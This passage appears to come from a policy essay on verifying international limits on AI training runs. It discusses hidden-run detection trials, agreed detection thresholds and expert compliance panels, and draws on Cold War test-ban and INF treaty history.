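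In one such trial, American and Chinese engineers could take turns hiding a training run on a shared cluster while the others tried to find it. If they found nine of ten hidden runs, sceptics and supporters would have a specific detection rate to debate. But each side would probably withhold its best evasion methods, so the detection rate for real violations could be lower.

Governments can still disagree after their experts agree. In 1958, scientists from both blocs concluded in Geneva that a network of monitoring stations could verify a complete test ban. New American data soon made detection look harder, and the Soviet Union objected to reopening the question. A trial of AI monitoring should therefore come with a schedule for revising its conclusions, so that neither side can treat a revision based on new data as a broken promise.

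Agreed thresholds would address the dispute over adequacy. Before a limit took effect, the parties would state how large a hidden training run the system had to detect, how reliably and how quickly. They might require it to detect a run of 10^26 FLOP within 30 days, with 90 per cent reliability. A critic who later demanded proof that no hidden run of any size existed would be asking to change the agreement. The parties would need to revisit the numbers as training methods improved, and they should count repeated small breaches together. Ford warns that a pattern of violations can become serious even if each one is minor.

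A trusted panel could examine evidence that governments can't publish. Daley suggests vetted experts who agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to test for, disclose their funding and have others repeat their work. They would keep sensitive methods secret but publish their conclusions and how uncertain they were. In the 9M729 dispute, such a panel might have compared American tracking data with Russian records of the missile's flights. The treaty had a joint commission for compliance questions, but its members represented the two governments in dispute, and its meetings in 2016 and 2017 didn't resolve the matter.

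Choosing the panel would be contentious. In 1961, the Soviet Union rejected a single administrator for the test ban's monitoring system and demanded a three-member body, because it did not believe one person could be neutral. A panel on AI would probably need some members nominated by each side and others acceptable to both. If each government could veto a finding, the panel would be useless in the cases that mattered. The panel could avoid this by publishing a divided opinion, with each member's estimate of the chance that a violation had occurred and the evidence that would change that estimate.
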